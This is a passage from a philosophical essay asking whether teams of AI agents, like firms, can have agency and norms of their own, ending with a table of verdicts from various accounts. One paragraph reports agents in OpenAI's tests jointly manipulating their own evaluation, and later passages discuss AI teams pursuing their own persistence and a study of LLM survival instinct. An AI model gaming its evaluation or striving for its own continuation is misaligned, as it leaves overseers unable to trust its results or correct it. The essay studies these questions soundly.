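Stapleton and Froese distinguish a group agent whose members are themselves agents, as an ant colony may be, from one whose members are only systems. Neither the software teams they considered in 2015 nor the programs in those teams were agents. Observers drew each program's boundaries, designers set its goals, and nothing the team pursued helped it persist. If engineers managed to build a team that pursued its own persistence, it would be an agent made of systems that aren't agents, so Stapleton and Froese wouldn't call it genuine collective agency.

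They do think that artificial parts can produce something new together. They describe an experiment with two robots, each with a single artificial neuron. While the robots interacted, their neurons showed oscillations and chaos, which one such neuron can't produce alone. This behavior is a property of the pair, but it doesn't yet amount to a need.

It would be easier to judge whether an AI collective has norms of its own if its parts were mere systems, like those of a bacterium. If a team of programs turned out to need something that none of the programs needed, we couldn't attribute the need to its members, as we might attribute a firm's needs to its staff.

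Software agents also differ from employees like Ana in that they don't demand a better offer to stay in the group, so the team needs only enough revenue to satisfy its suppliers and perhaps an owner. Törnberg points out that people can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, which weakens the reputations and mutual obligations that human institutions rely on.

Agents do bring norms to a business, however. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from the models' training to be helpful, which led them to run the business like a friend who wants to be nice. The religious founders who close their restaurants on Sundays also bring a norm to their business, but the models' norm came from the company that trained them rather than from a life outside work.

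A group of agents can also acquire aims that nobody assigned. The agents in OpenAI's tests worked together to manipulate their own evaluation, which wasn't part of their tasks. Such an aim isn't simply a derived norm, but it isn't clearly an intrinsic one either, since the group didn't need to manipulate an evaluation to persist. Goals that surprise a collective's designers are therefore not enough to show that it has norms of its own.

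The philosopher Christian List makes the most direct argument for treating firms and AI systems alike in his 2021 work on group agency and AI, which Fourie describes. He defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. Biological, social and electronic "hardware" can all support agency in this sense, and both a firm and a team of programs can meet the definition. But the definition doesn't restrict what an agent aims at, so List's argument establishes that firms and AI systems can both be agents and leaves open whether either has intrinsic norms.

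Existing AI businesses still include people, so they are poor tests of whether conclusions about firms carry over to AI collectives. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an AI manager called Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

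A clearer case would be the translation team after its owner has died without heirs. The agents keep finding customers, translating and paying for their server, and they replace any agent that fails. The customers would be just as happy with another service. Then the price of computing rises and the team stops operating.

If survival gives a bakery norms, then the team of programs has also failed by its own standard, and that standard can't be attributed to an owner or an employee. This makes the team a better candidate than the bakery for having norms of its own. But if the programs feel nothing, a reason to regret the team's failure is no easier to find than a reason to regret the bakery's closing when everyone there agreed to it. The objection that needing something in order to last doesn't make lasting good therefore applies to both, while the objection that the needs belong to the members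 applies mainly to firms.

If the programs could feel, stopping might matter for their own sake, as losing a job matters to Ana, but this would be a reason to care about the agents rather than the team. Stapleton and Froese doubt that a group could have a point of view of its own. They think that feeling depends on a specialized part of the body that monitors and regulates the rest, and that social interaction can hardly supply an equivalent. A program that could read and adjust the internal states of every agent in a team might come closer to an equivalent than any manager can, though that alone wouldn't show that the team felt anything.

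### Verdicts on firms and AI collectives

The verdicts in the main accounts concern different things, including self-production, agency and norms. A dagger (†) marks a verdict that follows from an account's reasoning but that its author didn't state.

| Account | Firms | AI collectives |
|---|---|---|
| Maturana | Don't produce themselves | Don't produce themselves† |
| Varela | Don't produce themselves, but might be autonomous | Might be autonomous† |
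| Luhmann | Produce themselves as chains of decisions | Produce themselves only if agents can understand messages† |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Could be agents in principle† | Current language models aren't agents, but a team of programs could be in principle† |
| Stapleton and Froese | Institutions may be agents | Software teams weren't agents in 2015, but future ones could be |
| Lewis-Martin | Have norms that come from what they need to persist | Have such norms if they are closed and precarious† |
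| Velasquez | Have intentions only in an as-if sense | Have intentions only in an as-if sense† |
| Leffler | Only mimic agents, because they feel nothing | Only mimic agents, unless they can feel† |
| List | Are agents | Can be agents, since electronic systems can† |
| Morrison and Mota | Have a purpose of their own, to sustain lasting intentions | Have such a purpose if others can rely on their intentions† |
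| Jaeger | Don't manufacture themselves, so have no goals of their own† | Have no goals of their own |
| Fenoglio | Answer to norms that people enforce† | Have conventions that become norms only through people |
| *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* | Have survival imperatives of their own† | May have survival imperatives of their own† |
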